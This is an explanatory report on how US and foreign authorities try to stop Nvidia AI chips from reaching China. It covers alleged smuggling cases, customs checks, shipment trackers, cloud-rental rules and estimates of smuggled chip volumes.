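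Officers compare the exporter's electronic declaration with what they know about the parties and pick some shipments for a closer look. They can detain goods during the check and seize them if they find a violation. The government can then take ownership through forfeiture.

An older text of the export regulations, reproduced by Chan Robles, let officials stop goods from being loaded if they had "reasonable cause to believe" that the export broke the rules. Customs officers could also search any ship or aircraft carrying exports. Today the Bureau of Industry and Security has its own armed agents, who can search, detain and seize items about to be exported illegally, along with the vehicles carrying them. The agents can also order a company to return goods to the United States, but a buyer in Shenzhen has little reason to comply.

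American customs officers have ample authority at American ports, but they have difficulty choosing what to open. No inspection rate for outbound cargo appears to be public, and the nearest figure comes from a program that screens air cargo entering the United States. GAO estimated that the program's targeting system picked fewer than 0.5% of shipments for manual review and that CBP put a temporary hold on about one in a million, according to FreightWaves' *Audit recommends enhancements for DHS air cargo security programs*. The program exists mainly to keep dangerous cargo off aircraft, so these rates are only a rough guide to how often officers look for smuggled chips.

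The program screens the names and addresses of the sender and recipient, the description of the cargo, the number of packages and the weight. A smuggler can invent all of these except the number of packages and the weight. CBP says it holds few shipments because most of the cargo comes from known, high-volume shippers. A smuggler who ships through an established courier gets some of the benefit of the courier's reputation.

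### Twenty-seven servers to Kuala Lumpur

Federal prosecutors allege that Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. His purchases included 27 servers with H100 chips, for about $7.6 million. A packing list shows them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. Prosecutors say that soon afterward, one of Lui's partners emailed a Malaysian government official that all 27 had gone to China.

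Exports to ordinary buyers in Malaysia and Singapore needed no license at the time, as The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* noted. An officer who opened the crates in Los Angeles would have found real servers on their way to a permitted country. If Lui meant them for China all along, the export was illegal, because US law applies export controls based on the final destination. But inspecting the cargo would not have revealed that intent, because the evidence of it was in his emails and bank records.

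Customs officers have even less to act on when the exporter is honest, because nothing illegal has happened yet when the servers leave Los Angeles. The new license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries helps a little, since an unlicensed shipment there now stands out unless the buyer has an American parent company.

The size of the load also matters. An eight-H100 server of Nvidia's own make weighs about 130 kilograms, or about 170 in its packaging. Its crate takes up roughly 0.7 cubic meters. For 27 servers that gives:

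weight = 27 × 170 kg ≈ 4,600 kg

volume = 27 × 0.7 m³ ≈ 19 m³

Some manufacturers' servers are lighter, so the true weight could be lower. Either way, this load can't go through an airport as luggage. It has to travel as freight, with a carrier's records and usually a customs declaration, which helps investigators later. But it is an ordinary amount of freight. It would fit in one truck, fill less than a third of a 40-foot container, and use about a twentieth of a large cargo plane's weight capacity.

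At $7.6 million, the load was worth about $1,650 a kilogram. Even air freight at $10 a kilogram would add less than 1% to the cost, so a smuggler can afford several extra flights to disguise the route. The whole $300 million would have taken about 40 loads like this one, or one every two and a half weeks for two years. The number of loads may have been higher, because some of Lui's servers allegedly held older, cheaper A100 chips.

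### Labels that said SANDKYAN

In the Houston case, officers stopped goods after at least one load had gone through. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty. The Wire China reconstructed the route from court documents.

In October 2024 Hsu's shell company bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million. A baseboard is a circuit board that holds up to eight processors. Each one cost $180,000, nearly two-thirds the price of one of Lui's complete servers, and was less bulky because it had no case, fans or power supplies. Hsu told Lenovo that the user was in the United States, so Lenovo treated the deal as a domestic sale, which needs no export license. A month later an international courier collected the boards in North Carolina, took them to New York and flew them to Singapore and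 then Hong Kong.

In February 2025 Hsu tried to export his next load, 32 baseboards that were the first part of a $55.6 million order. He had told Lenovo that a Thai AI company would use them. BIS agents intercepted the shipment in Atlanta. It is unclear whether they already suspected Hsu or noticed something in the paperwork.

Investigators say that Gong then directed workers at warehouses in the New York area to cover Nvidia's labels and barcodes with stickers reading "SANDKYAN," a brand that doesn't exist. They found five shipments relabeled this way. The export papers described the contents as "adapters" going to Canada, and the goods probably continued from there to China.

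Relabeling is meant to fool officers who open the crate. If they expect computer parts and find unfamiliar circuit boards with a dull brand name, they may well close it again. Canada was also a good choice of destination, because exporters usually don't have to file an electronic declaration for goods that will stay there and need no license, which leaves officers less information to screen.

A tip ended the operation by alerting agents in early May 2025 to pallets of Nvidia processors in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later, BIS sent an undercover agent. Agents then quietly removed the processors, and the smugglers concluded that thieves had taken them. A person connected to the Hong Kong buyer offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom.

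BIS played along. On May 27 a team Yuan had allegedly organized inspected the goods, opening the SANDKYAN boxes and comparing the boards with photographs showing Nvidia's labels. An associate wired the $1 million to a government-controlled bank account. The smugglers returned the next day with three trucks, and BIS detained the goods.

Official accounts of the Houston seizures differ on whether the total includes cash. The Texas prosecutors' version of the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* refers in its headline to more than $50 million in GPUs. The department's national version gives the total as over $50 million in "Nvidia technologies and cash." The ring exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of hardware, so officers probably recovered less than a third of it.

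### A property company that bought supercomputers

Prosecutors in Tampa allege that four people bought Nvidia processors through a company called Janford Realtor, which never handled a property sale. The indictment, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), covers four exports through Malaysia and Thailand. The first two took 400 A100 processors to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped the other two, which contained ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

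The first 400 chips got through even though the exporter was a property company. That mismatch should have drawn attention, because an officer could see it without opening anything. Software can compare exporters' names with their cargo, but company names often don't describe the business, and a smuggler can register a company whose name fits the cargo. Homeland Security Investigations, the Defense Department's criminal investigators and BIS handled the case. Prosecutors haven't explained publicly how they learned of the later shipments.

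### A permit check in Taiwan

The Keelung case, in northern Taiwan, is the best example of a routine border control working, but it also shows how much can get through beforehand. Prosecutors there indicted a group in August 2026 over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, and 74 of the servers allegedly reached China. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reported eight defendants, while EconoTimes and Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* reported nine.

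Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary sold B300 servers only to approved buyers who promised not to pass them to customers in China. Orders of eight or more also required a site inspection. The trading firm Flying Tiger Tech allegedly ordered 130, claiming they were for its own use in Taiwan, and provided a price quotation for data-center space when it should have had a lease. Inspectors visited in September 2025 and found a working site that lacked the racks, power and bandwidth for 130 servers, but nobody raised the problem. Prosecutors say sales managers at Nvidia and Super Micro were helping the buyer.

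Of the 74 servers, 16 went straight to China in January 2026, 50 went through Indonesia, and eight went to a Japanese company that the defendants controlled and then through Hong Kong. Prosecutors said in May that the suspects had falsified the name and destination of the merchandise on an export declaration, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*.

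The other 56 servers were supposed to go to Japan. Tom's Hardware writes that before they left, "customers" (probably a misprint for customs) asked for the permit that Taiwan requires for strategic high-tech goods. The defendants applied with forged pages from Super Micro's website, but the scheme was discovered and the servers stayed in Taiwan.

Asking for a permit takes less work than opening a crate. The officer doesn't have to know what a B300 looks like or where the buyer will send it, and the smuggler has to produce a document from a government office that may ask its own questions. But the officer will know to ask only if the declaration describes the goods well enough to show that they need a permit, and a declaration of "adapters" would not have done so.

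Taiwan had not adopted American-style bans on AI chip exports, so prosecutors relied on charges of forgery and other domestic offenses, according to Jacobs in *Taiwan is cracking down on AI chip smuggling*. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reported that in October 2026 the government moved to stricter controls on AI servers bound for China, with five-year prison terms.

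### Border stops and investigators' seizures

Seizure announcements often combine goods that officers stopped at a port with goods that investigators found in a warehouse. The table separates the two because a port check can in principle catch a smuggler nobody has heard of, while a warehouse raid depends on a tip or an informant. Many of the claims in these cases are still allegations.

| Goods | What happened | Who stopped them |
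|---|---|---|
| Houston, 60 baseboards | Reached Hong Kong | Nobody |
| Houston, 32 baseboards | Detained at Atlanta on the way out | BIS agents |
| Houston, relabeled pallets | Detained in New Jersey | BIS agents, after a tip |
| Los Angeles, 27 servers | Reached China | Nobody |
| Tampa, 400 A100s | Reached China | Nobody |
| Tampa, 10 supercomputers and 50 H200s | Never reached China | Investigators; the place is not public |
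| Keelung, 74 servers | Reached China | Nobody |
| Keelung, 56 servers | Held in Taiwan | Probably customs, over a permit |

Taiwanese investigators also seized 50 servers in May 2026, when a coast guard unit working for the prosecutors searched 12 homes and offices. It is unclear whether those were among the 56. If they were, a permit check led to a seizure away from the port.

Only the Atlanta and Keelung stops clearly caught goods leaving a country, and export enforcement agents made the Atlanta stop. Ordinary customs work may be more effective than these cases suggest, because prosecutors publicize large conspiracies, and a company that has one crate seized at a port may never appear in an indictment.

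### Trackers hidden in the packaging

American agents have also let suspect shipments go and followed them. US authorities secretly put location trackers in some shipments of servers they thought likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters report carried in The Citizen, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. Customs officers used the same method in 1985, when they intercepted a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment at a Houston airport with a search warrant and installed a tracker in it.

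People in the supply chain described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips that had large trackers on the boxes, some about the size of a smartphone, and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. Agents sometimes install trackers with only administrative approval, but a judge's warrant makes the results easier to use in a criminal case. They may tell the manufacturer if it isn't a suspect, or they may not. Dell said it was not aware of such a program.

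A tracker can show that a shipment with convincing papers went on to Shenzhen, which an officer in Los Angeles could not do with Lui's 27 servers. It also works while the server is switched off, so it covers the part of the journey that a timed reply from the chip misses. But it is more useful for building a case and identifying a route than for stopping that particular shipment, because American agents can no longer reach the goods once the signal comes from China. Agents would have to act at the transit point, with the help of the government there.

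Smugglers know about the trackers. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they routinely search diverted servers for them. An affidavit in a case against two Chinese nationals in California quotes a message to one defendant: "Pay attention to see if there is a tracker on it." The search takes time and may miss a device inside a server, but a smuggler who finds one learns that the shipment is under investigation. Reuters could not establish how often agents use trackers. Agents put them only in selected shipments, so the method depends on officials already being suspicious.

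### What transit states can do

Once a server has left the United States with acceptable paperwork, the customs officers best placed to stop it work for another government. They enforce their own country's laws, and their government may earn a good deal from the trade.

Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said it would act against businesses that use Singapore to get around them or that break its own laws, HeadTopics reported. In 2025, Singaporean authorities arrested people on charges of misleading suppliers about where servers would end up, which don't depend on American rules. Police can use such charges against a dishonest buyer, but customs officers have less basis to act if the declaration at the Singaporean border is accurate.

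Wong says most chips billed to Singapore never enter the country. A Singaporean company can order servers, receive the invoice and have them delivered from Taiwan to Indonesia. Singapore's police can still examine the company's records, but its customs officers cannot inspect the shipment.

Malaysia introduced its export permit rule in July 2025, too late to apply to Lui's alleged shipments in 2023 and 2024. The rule gives Malaysian officers the kind of legal ground that officers in Taiwan apparently used to hold the 56 servers.

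The Malaysian government also wants evidence before it acts. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said in November 2026 that Malaysia had received no proof that data-center tenants had re-exported chips in breach of US rules. He asked for the names of any who had and the manifests they submitted, adding, "We cannot simply accuse." Requiring proof is reasonable for a prosecution but too demanding for a customs inspection, because officers open crates when they don't yet have proof. American agents who suspect a particular company could help by passing on the serial numbers and flight details before the servers leave.

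Hong Kong is a poor place to rely on customs, because its government says it enforces United Nations sanctions but not those of individual countries. Goods from Houston and Keelung allegedly passed through it. Traders in Shenzhen keep Nvidia servers in warehouses on both sides of the boundary with Hong Kong and show them only to buyers who have paid in advance, according to The Insider's *WP*, a Russian account of Washington Post reporting. The last useful place to stop a server flown to Hong Kong is therefore the country it leaves from.

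When one route becomes riskier, smugglers can add another country. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan authorities arrest three on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China* reports that the Keelung case was the first to reveal Japan as a transit point, even though Japan is a close US ally with strict customs enforcement. That strictness may have helped the smugglers, since a declaration for Japan looks safer than one for Hong Kong. Every government on the list of alleged routes, from Canada to Thailand, would need both a reason to inspect the goods and a legal ground to hold them.

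### China's customs officers

China's own customs service is the one best able to keep Nvidia chips out of the country, because its officers control the ports of entry and answer to a government that can ban an import by order. In 2026 Beijing ordered customs officials to block the H200, which Washington had cleared for sale, and later the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card, Tom's Hardware reported in May.

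The order reversed the usual roles, since Nvidia had an American license to export chips that China refused to admit. The quantities were also much larger than in any smuggling case. The Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies in early 2026, according to The Insider. As of April no H200 had shipped because the two governments disagreed about the conditions, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Beijing has been urging Chinese companies to buy domestic processors, so it may want to keep out a chip that competes with them.

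The block hasn't closed the market for smuggled chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* reported in 2025 that traders in China can legally buy and sell them once they have paid the taxes. China's customs service has little reason to help Washington find smuggled B300s. The H200 order may have helped smugglers, because buyers who can't import a licensed chip have another reason to buy an unlicensed one.

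### How many losses a smuggler can absorb

Seizures discourage smuggling financially only if they take more than the smuggler earns on the rest. Suppose a smuggler pays a price c for each server, sells the ones that arrive for c(1 + m), where m is the markup, and loses a share p of them to seizure. The average sale income per server bought is (1 − p) × c(1 + m). It equals the cost c when:

m = p ÷ (1 − p)

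If officers seize 2% of shipments, a smuggler can cover the loss with a markup of about 2%. If they seize 30%, the markup must be about 43%, because the sale of seven servers has to cover the cost of ten. Opening one crate in 200 at random would add only about 0.5% to the price a smuggler must charge, even if officers recognized every smuggled server in the crates they opened.

The formula also works in reverse. With a markup of m, a smuggler breaks even while losing a share m ÷ (1 + m) of the servers. Press reports of black-market prices for eight-processor servers imply these limits:

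| Date and chip | Price in China | US price | Markup | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, B200 | $420,000–490,000 | About a third less | About 50% | 33% |
| April 2026, B300 | About $1 million | About $550,000 | 82% | 45% |
| Mid-2026, B300 | About $1.1 million | $400,000–550,000 | 100–175% | 50–64% |
| November 2026, B300 | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 400–580% | 80–85% |

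The 2025 prices come from Financial Times reporting summarized by Tom's Hardware, and the April prices come from Reuters via The Standard. The mid-2026 Chinese price and lower US estimate come from Thubron's article *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. The November quotes come from Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, and from The Insider.

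These limits overstate the losses a smuggler can absorb, because the formula leaves out freight, false papers and middlemen's shares. If such costs add 20% to the purchase price, a 50% markup covers losses of only 20%, not 33%. The formula also treats a seizure as the loss of one shipment, when it may expose the whole route and lead to arrests. But at the November prices, a smuggler with 20% in extra costs could still lose three servers in four and break even.

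Asking prices may also exceed what buyers pay. By early December, resellers in Shenzhen had run out of B300s and were steering customers to older H200s, H100s and A100s, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). A quote for a server that resellers can't deliver is weak evidence of a smuggler's profit. One Shenzhen trader told the Washington Post that tighter restrictions raise prices, but that beyond some point demand becomes very low, which hurts business.

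Better enforcement probably caused part of the price increase. The sources who gave Reuters the April price linked the shortage to the March prosecution of Super Micro's co-founder and to strong demand for computing power. Seizures reduce the number of servers that arrive, but they also raise the price of those that get through, which helps fund further smuggling.

The group in the Keelung case got 74 servers out and lost 56, or 43%. By a rough calculation, it needed a markup of about 76% on the 74 to break even. Tom's Hardware put the profit on them at $21.2 million, or about $287,000 each. Taiwanese prosecutors valued similar servers at about $312,500 each in May. At that price the markup would be 92%, and the group would have come out about $3.7 million ahead even if it had paid for all 56 lost servers and recovered nothing. At the US price of about $500,000 from late 2025, losing the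 56 would have left it nearly $7 million behind.

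## Renting computing power from chips that stay abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip and doesn't want to pay black-market prices for a smuggled one can rent time on one abroad. It can open an account with a data center in Malaysia, for example, send its code and data over the internet, and get the results back the same way. If it is training an AI model, the main result is a file of model weights. A trillion weights of 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry to Shanghai in under half an hour.

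Training data can take up far more space, and some companies have moved it by hand. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data for training models on Nvidia chips there.

Chokepoints, tracing and border checks all fail to stop customers from renting chips that stay abroad. TSMC made the chips for Nvidia, a lawful customer. The server is at the address in the seller's records, has the right serial number, and would pass a timed location check. It crosses no border after delivery, so customs officers never see it again. Inspecting the racks would not reveal who was using the processors, because only the operator's billing and login records show that.

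### How Chinese companies came to rent abroad

According to The Legal 500, BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that renting out computing power was outside its rules, and reaffirmed it in 2014. BIS reasoned that a cloud provider ships nothing to its customer. So when BIS barred Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries from buying advanced chips in October 2023, renting appeared to remain legal, and demand moved to data centers in Southeast Asia.

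No complete count of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad appears to be public, but reports on individual operators suggest a large trade. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose main customers included Alibaba, imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025, more than half of them Blackwell chips, Thairath reported from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, planned to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, according to W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). Aolani was then running about $100 million worth of hardware, one twenty-fifth of the value of the planned chips.

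Another Malaysian data center, A201, is due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers for a Chinese technology company, according to a New York Times report cited in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used to lead, and The New York Times alleged that he had tried to weaken the restrictions on chip sales to China.

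Thairath reported that Nvidia saw these rentals as a way to keep the United States ahead in AI, while some security officials and politicians called them a loophole. Renting leaves Washington some influence that smuggling doesn't, because an operator can close a customer's account and nobody can recall a server smuggled into Shenzhen. But once a customer has trained its model and downloaded the weights, it no longer needs the account.

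### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to business filings described in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* describes 7Road as a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. Swiftdata, a Singapore company, has been Megaspeed's registered owner since late 2023. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

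The company's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. But it spent less than $1 million in cash on investments in 2024, so suppliers, lenders or customers must have financed most of the hardware. The published figures don't identify them. Tom's Hardware reported that Megaspeed bought its servers through Aivres, the California arm of the Chinese technology company Inspur. W.Media named Aivres as Aolani's supplier too.

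Investigators have been looking into whether Megaspeed or its partners shipped chips to China, which would be ordinary diversion, and whether Chinese interests secretly controlled the company. If Chinese interests did control it, the sales to it needed licenses even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Renting to Alibaba was a separate matter and appeared legal at the time.

The Commerce Department began its investigation in 2024. Singapore's police and customs service opened theirs in February 2025, without a request from any other government, according to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* (2026). They investigated whether servers that companies had declared as going to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere. In May 2025, US investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

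On June 24, 2025, BIS agents made their on-site check in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang, whom the US agencies describe as Megaspeed's chief executive. Neither government has published what the agents found. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month, and the Justice Department later took over as lead in a criminal investigation, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Both steps are consistent with the check having found problems, but US officials have not said why Nvidia listed the company.

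Accounts of Huang's role conflict. The Straits Times reports that she was managing director from March to November 2023, while Megaspeed says she left the company in August 2025. In February 2026, Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence of offenses over the server declarations. But they judged that she had played down her role in the company, gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

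Some evidence suggests that many of the servers stayed in Malaysia. Nvidia staff saw vast quantities of them in late 2025 at sites belonging to Bridge Data Centres, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). But Bridge had set aside only 68.4 megawatts for Megaspeed. If each processor drew 700 watts, as an H100 does, 136,000 of them would need about 95 megawatts before counting cooling and other equipment, so Megaspeed would have had to run some of them at its other sites.

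In February 2026 Bridge told its lenders that another company had taken over all of Megaspeed's capacity, but it was still unclear where the servers would go. Malaysia's trade ministry says it never gave Megaspeed's local subsidiary, Speedmatrix, a permit to export chips. It is checking with customs whether any left the country, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia*, a Romanian report.

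The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, along with six companies it linked to Megaspeed. According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, the six include Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing of Apex a mistake and denied diverting chips. Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with US export controls, and prosecutors have not announced charges against it.

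The listing followed two weeks of political pressure. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. China calls the suspicion groundless. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion about it.

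Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the Megaspeed listing would have little effect because the Commerce Department left out "Footnote 4," a label that would have extended the listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* notes that US rules already cover advanced AI chips made in Taiwan, and that the listing adds a presumption that license applications will be denied. The omission therefore matters mainly for weaker chips.

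### The 12 million TPP threshold

The November 2026 rule added Section 744.24 to the EAR. A company now needs a license to send advanced computing items to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center gives, or will give, companies from Macau or D:5 countries access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP." This is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved:

aggregate TPP = number of chips × TPP per chip

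For H100s, 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so the 758th chip crosses the line. National Law Review worked out the equivalents for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 (95 eight-chip servers) |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB300 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Three GB300 racks total about 11.7 million TPP, just under the threshold. The 95 H100 servers would cost about $27 million at the price in the Los Angeles case. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s would total about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the threshold.

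This threshold is low by BIS's earlier standards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice as much computing power in a year without a license. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, whereas 758 H100 processors alone draw about half a megawatt.

BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers," which share resources and workloads as a single whole. A digital connection is enough to link them, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting one Chinese customer's chips among several connected buildings. The count also seems to combine customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as the access that covered companies receive at a data center, so two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together exceed the limit.

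### Knowing a customer's customers

A chip seller must now find out who rents from the data center it supplies. It must obtain the data center's checks on those customers, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls them. If the data center won't or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt.

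According to Holland & Knight, the rule also applies if a data center's customer isn't Chinese but is training a model for a Chinese company. Otherwise, a Chinese company could hire a Singapore startup to train the model and send back the weights. But a hardware seller in Texas will rarely know what model a data center's tenant is training, or for whom. Megaspeed's filings gave its owner's address in Singapore, yet two governments were still uncertain who ran it.

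The duty to get a license continues after delivery. Suppose a data center in Japan buys 5,000 H100s for Japanese customers and later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a license even though no chip has moved. WilmerHale notes that this rule has no exception for American-owned data centers abroad, whereas the separate license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries does.

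### Recommender systems and the 90-day deadline

A license isn't necessary if the data center provides the computing power only for a "commercial recommender system," which ranks or suggests products or content, and the company reports the arrangement to BIS. BIS says such systems don't pose the same security threat. ByteDance could therefore run TikTok's recommendations on rented chips abroad. The exemption excludes systems that generate new content, according to The Legal 500. Because the same chips can train a language model when they aren't running recommendations, BIS would need the operator's job records to check that they are used only for recommendations.

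Data centers that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from November 19, 2026, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue. WilmerHale points out that BIS didn't identify which existing prohibition such a license would lift, or define "significant," though the term apparently refers to the 12 million threshold. Data centers that continue without a license "face future export restrictions." That threat is serious for an operator planning to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it needs.

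### Whether an older rule already covered rentals

BIS also claims that many of these rentals broke the law before the new rule existed. Since 2023, Section 744.23 has required a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS now says that "for" has always covered a Chinese company that buys the chips indirectly or remotely uses more than 50% of a data center's computing power, as well as the company that receives the chips. BIS says companies that broke this rule should submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

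The older rule depends on a customer's share of the data center, while Section 744.24 depends on the amount of computing power, so they can give opposite answers:

| Data center | Rented to Chinese companies | Older rule, as BIS reads it | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | All 100 (1.6 million TPP) | License needed | No license |
| 20,000 H100s | 5,000 (79 million TPP) | No license | License needed |

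Lawyers object that BIS had given companies good reason to believe otherwise. WilmerHale quotes earlier BIS advice that "The service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR." BIS also supported a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it authority over cloud access. The bill has not become law, and BIS would have needed it less if the agency already had that authority.

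BIS's later statements didn't give much warning either. In May 2025, National Law Review reported, BIS warned about chips used to train models for weapons or military-intelligence users, which implied that the warning did not cover ordinary commercial rentals. A year later, BIS restated the 2023 license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers in places like Singapore. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) says that guidance concerned the companies receiving the chips. Another National Law Review article mocked the November claim as a retroactive ban.

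BIS can argue from the text of the 2023 rule. The rule restricts companies exporting hardware, while the old opinions were about a cloud provider selling a service, and exporting a chip "for" someone can mean more than exporting it "to" them. But the 50% test appears in the explanation BIS published in 2026, so a seller could hardly have applied it in 2024. Criminal charges require proof of a willful violation, which would be hard to show here, but civil penalties don't. A company that rented to Alibaba in 2024 must therefore decide whether to report itself for something its lawyers may have approved.

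### Customers the new rule would miss

A data center can rent 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a license under Section 744.24. At full speed, those chips could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16-bit numbers in a year. Real training runs achieve perhaps a third to a half of that, or roughly 10²⁵, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Because TPP measures speed and not duration, renting 7,570 chips for a month requires a license but renting 757 for a year does not, even though the year provides more computing. The older rule would still apply if Chinese customers used more than half of the data center, so they would do better to rent from a large operator.

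Renting from several unrelated operators is harder for officials to detect. Ten companies could each stay below the limit while renting 700 H100s to the same Chinese customer, giving it 7,000 chips and 111 million TPP in total. Training one large model across all ten sites would be slow, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. If the customer connected the sites to do this, they might count as linked data centers, though the operators might not know about the connection. The customer could run a finished model for users, or do many small experiments, without connecting the sites. BIS could find this pattern only by comparing the customer lists of all ten companies, and Section 744.24 doesn't require operators below the limit to report their rentals.

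A data center in Virginia could rent 10,000 H100s to a Chinese company without a license under this rule, because nobody has exported the chips. National Law Review notes that the rule applies only to foreign data centers. Other US laws still apply, including those against helping foreign weapons programs, and American officials can get records from Virginia far more easily than from Malaysia. But the customer gets the same computing power. In November BIS also removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on the weights of advanced models, so the company could generally download its trained model from Virginia without an export license.

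## How many chips get through, and what deters smugglers

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring into China, because successful shipments are recorded as something else. Researchers have estimated the total from court cases, interviews with sellers in China and trade statistics. Their central estimates for 2024 and 2025 total several hundred thousand chips, but the ranges are very wide. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which they would have less reason to do if smugglers could bring them as many as they wanted.

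Smugglers carry several generations of chips, so many estimates use H100-equivalents, which measure a chip's computing power relative to an H100's. An H200 counts as 1, a B200 as about 2.3, and the 400 A100s in the Tampa case as 126 in total. Like TPP, the unit doesn't measure memory.

### The main estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023), a Washington think tank, expected smugglers to bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China in 2023, or plausibly a few thousand. For 2024, CNAS (2025) estimated about 140,000, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Some of that increase was probably real, because in October 2023 the US blocked sales of the weakened chips Nvidia had made for China.

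CNAS multiplied the number of sellers in China by the chips each one sells in a year. Reporters had found 70 to 100 sellers in mid-2024. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which reuses the method, the ranges were 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips each. The middle of each range, measured in ratios, gives:

75 sellers × 1,560 chips ≈ 117,000 chips

That is close to CNAS's median. The weak point is the estimate of sales per seller, since the top of its range is 59 times the bottom. Sellers may also exaggerate, or several may offer the same stock.

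Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure averages two models, one that uses CNAS's seller-based method and one that starts from court cases and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 for the same period. The two estimates agree fairly well but aren't independent, because Zakaria started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and one of Epoch AI's models uses CNAS's method.

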